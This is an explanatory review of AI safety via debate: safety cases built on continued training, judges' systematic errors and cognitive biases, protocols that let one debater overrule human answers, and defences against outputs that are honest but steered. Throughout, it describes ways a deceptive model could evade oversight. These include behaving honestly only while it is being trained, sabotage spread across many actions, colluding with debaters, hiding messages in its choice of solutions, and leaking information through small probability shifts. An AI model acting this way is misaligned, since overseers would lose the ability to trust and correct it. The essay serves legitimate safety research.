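Training could produce a system that is honest only when it believes it is being trained. Buhl and colleagues deal with this by never stopping training. The developer keeps using debates to assess every answer and action, and regularly updates the model.

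This works only if the system can't do much harm between updates. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and 1% of them are bad. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that the agent chooses those ten actions to do as much damage as possible. The run is then safe if sabotage would take many more than ten bad actions. But the average would also be 1% if 99 runs were perfect and every action in one run was bad, so the developer needs a limit on the errors in each run.

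As a further check, a version of the model debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate had an independent 10% chance of missing a fault, all five debates in a set of five would miss it once in 100,000. But the debates are not independent if the judges share a blind spot, and all five may then miss the fault every time.

The argument fails where a single action could be disastrous, because retraining afterwards would be too late. Buhl and colleagues think these cases probably include the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope careful early deployments could still help with research on making later systems safe.

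*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. In those industries, a safety case guides decisions throughout a system's life, whereas alignment researchers tend to write one to justify a finished system. Continued training partly answers this criticism, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to build the system.

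Buhl and colleagues call their argument "not strong with current techniques". The July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* still describes the safety case as having "a lot more holes to fill".

### When people share a mistake

Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to secure. Unlike systematic errors, random slips should average out over many debates, although the number of judgements needed can be very large.

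Suppose a disease affects 1% of people. A test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy people. Alice falsely claims that most people who test positive have the disease, and splits this into three subclaims:

1. The disease affects 1% of people.
2. The test has the error rates just given.
3. With these figures, someone who tests positive probably has the disease.

Out of 1,000 people, ten have the disease. Nine of them test positive, but so do about 89 of the 990 healthy people, so someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of being ill. Bob knows this and disputes the third subclaim. The judge remembers that the test catches 90% of cases, thinks the subclaim sounds right, and rules for Alice.

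Unlike a debater facing an obfuscated argument, Bob found the flaw, but this did not change the outcome. Under prover-estimator rules, he would give the third subclaim a probability of 0. Alice would say "too low", and she would earn the full stake of 1, the largest in the debate, because of the judge's mistake.

Adding judges would make a wrong verdict more likely if most people share the mistake. The majority of 101 judges would be right more than 99.99% of the time if each had a 30% chance of a random slip, but wrong just as often if each had a 70% chance of making that mistake.

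The theorems still hold in this example because they treat the judge's answer as the truth, and the debate's result is correct given the judge's beliefs. The learning bound for wrong verdicts also helps little, because it depends on how many verdicts are wrong, and a shared misconception can produce a wrong verdict every time the question comes up.

The judge might avoid the error if the rules made Alice count the sick and healthy people separately, since the judge would then only have to compare nine with 89. But Alice has no reason to split the claim this way unless the rules require it, and whoever writes the rules has to know about the misconception to include that requirement.

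Large-scale training would probably also use a model to imitate human judges. The developer would then need to know how inaccurate human judges are and how much the model's judgements differ from theirs. Buhl and colleagues worry that the model could deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

### How easily judges go wrong

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how much presentation can sway a judge. They showed 369 people debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side's argument exploited first impressions, fallacies, jargon or length. The researchers gave these techniques to the correct side as often as to the wrong one. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards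 the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The data were too sparse to show an effect for any one technique.

The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. The result shows that such manipulations exist and work on people, but not how often trained debaters would find them. Judges were also right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The speaking order never varied within a story, so this gap may exist because two of the four stories were easier.

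Only 88 people correctly identified the manipulative side. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so learning to spot manipulative techniques might help people resist them.

Carro and colleagues tested whether AI judges on a panel could correct each other. They gave some judges a true belief about the topic and others a false one. When all the judges were copies of one model, majority voting preserved the majority's error, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed different models from 58% to 64%, while panels of identical models got slightly worse. The judges on the mixed panels also had different assigned personas, so it is unclear which difference helped.

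Some earlier evidence for human oversight may also be too optimistic. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed. They found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

Buhl and colleagues chose AI research as their setting partly because they expected people to be less biased about it than about moral questions, for example. A year later, three of the same researchers were less hopeful. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI safety research involves many tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. In a forum version of the paper, they add that debate may not work for these tasks because it has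 no good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, ten experiments that use the same faulty code provide little more evidence than one.

### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Theorists can try to write rules that tolerate some human error, since they can't remove it. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Bob may then choose up to a share ε of all possible questions and replace the human answers with whatever he likes. In the medical test example, he would change the answer to the third subclaim to "false" and win.

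Bob can also abuse this power, so Alice needs an argument that still holds when he does. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, which lets Bob change 100 answers. If Alice's case depends on a single answer, he changes it and wins. If it depends on a majority of 300 answers and 260 favour her, he can only reduce her lead to 160 against 140. If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on a share ε of the questions. This resembles the robustness condition in single-prover protocols, except that the errors come from people instead of the prover.

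The protocol depends on which questions are used to measure the 1% error rate. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they meet in ordinary life, most of them puzzles about probability. Trained debaters could learn to steer almost every debate towards such puzzles, and the judge would then be wrong most of the time even though the 1% figure was correct for ordinary life. The developer could instead measure errors on the questions that come up in debates, but it is much less safe to assume that people are right about 99% of those.

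Bob also can't write out a list of every question he would mark. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, as soon as the main question is known:

1. The judge draws questions at random and asks Cliff which ones he would reject, to confirm that he doesn't reject too many.
2. Alice and Bob debate as usual.
3. If the debate reaches a question for the human judge, Cliff says whether he rejects it. If he does, Bob chooses the answer.

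Restoring Cliff to the same saved state before each question keeps his answers consistent. But he must work out in advance which human answers could mislead the judge anywhere in the debate, which could be very hard. Irving doesn't know how to let him do this gradually as the debate goes on. It is also unclear how well the rules would work for debaters with limited computing power.

Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked how anyone could measure ε for questions whose true answers nobody knows. He also pointed out that if the set of possible questions is vast, those relevant to one debate may be a tiny share of it. Bob could then overrule every answer that mattered, and Alice could never win. Irving replied that larger and more expert teams could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, a developer could raise ε until the system stopped being useful and then lower it slightly.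 He conceded that the second option "isn't amazing", since it sets the safety margin by how large ε can be while the system remains useful.

### True answers that serve another purpose

All four claims in the safety case concern wrong answers and their consequences, but an AI system could do harm without giving a wrong answer. Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, consider tasks with many good solutions. A deceptive system asked which experiments to run first could give sound advice every time without ever mentioning weaknesses the researchers had overlooked. It could also choose, from several equally good programs, one that leaves an opening for a later attack or carries a hidden message. If it has 16 equally good answers to each question, each choice can carry four bits, so its answers to 1,000 questions can carry a message of 500 characters.

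Pfau and Irving would like the system to choose at random among good solutions. They propose another game:

1. Bob secretly chooses a rule that labels some outputs as bad.
2. Alice produces an output.
3. If Bob's rule doesn't label it as bad, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins if he can produce a similar output that is about as good at the task and escapes the label. Otherwise Alice wins.

If Alice always chose programs with the same hidden weakness, Bob could pick a rule that caught it and offer an equally good program without it. With unlimited computing power, Alice does best by choosing evenly among all high-scoring outputs. If every harmful output has a nearby harmless one that scores about as well, at least half of the outputs she chooses this way will be harmless.

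Half is a low standard, and Pfau and Irving present it as a starting point. One commenter objected that the game could even make a good Alice worse, because Bob could choose a rule that labelled harmless outputs as bad, which would reward her for harmful ones. The reply was that most rules would have nothing to do with safety, and that Alice would at least find it hard to pursue the same hidden aim across many answers. Protection against a single disastrous output would need a much stronger assumption. The commenter preferred to penalise a model for departing from what a careful person would write, but this requires people capable enough to imitate.

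*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a similar problem arises within a debate. Suppose Alice correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. She can choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance was the cause. Nobody asked about the cause, and Bob has no false statement to challenge.

Holland and colleagues study this mathematically in doubly-efficient debate with random human answers, where Alice states a probability at each step and Bob ignores small errors. Alice can shift every probability slightly in one direction if maintenance was to blame and in the other if it wasn't. Each shift reveals very little, but over a long debate the transcript can reveal a lot about the cause while Alice's chance of winning hardly changes. The result concerns how much information the transcript contains, and they didn't test whether a human judge would notice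 that information or be misled by it.

Their partial remedy lets Bob object when Alice's probabilities lean the same way over many steps, even if each one is close enough on its own. Checking a longer stretch of the debate catches smaller shifts but gives the judge more work. Alice could still avoid detection by varying the direction of her shifts in a pattern that cancels out on average.
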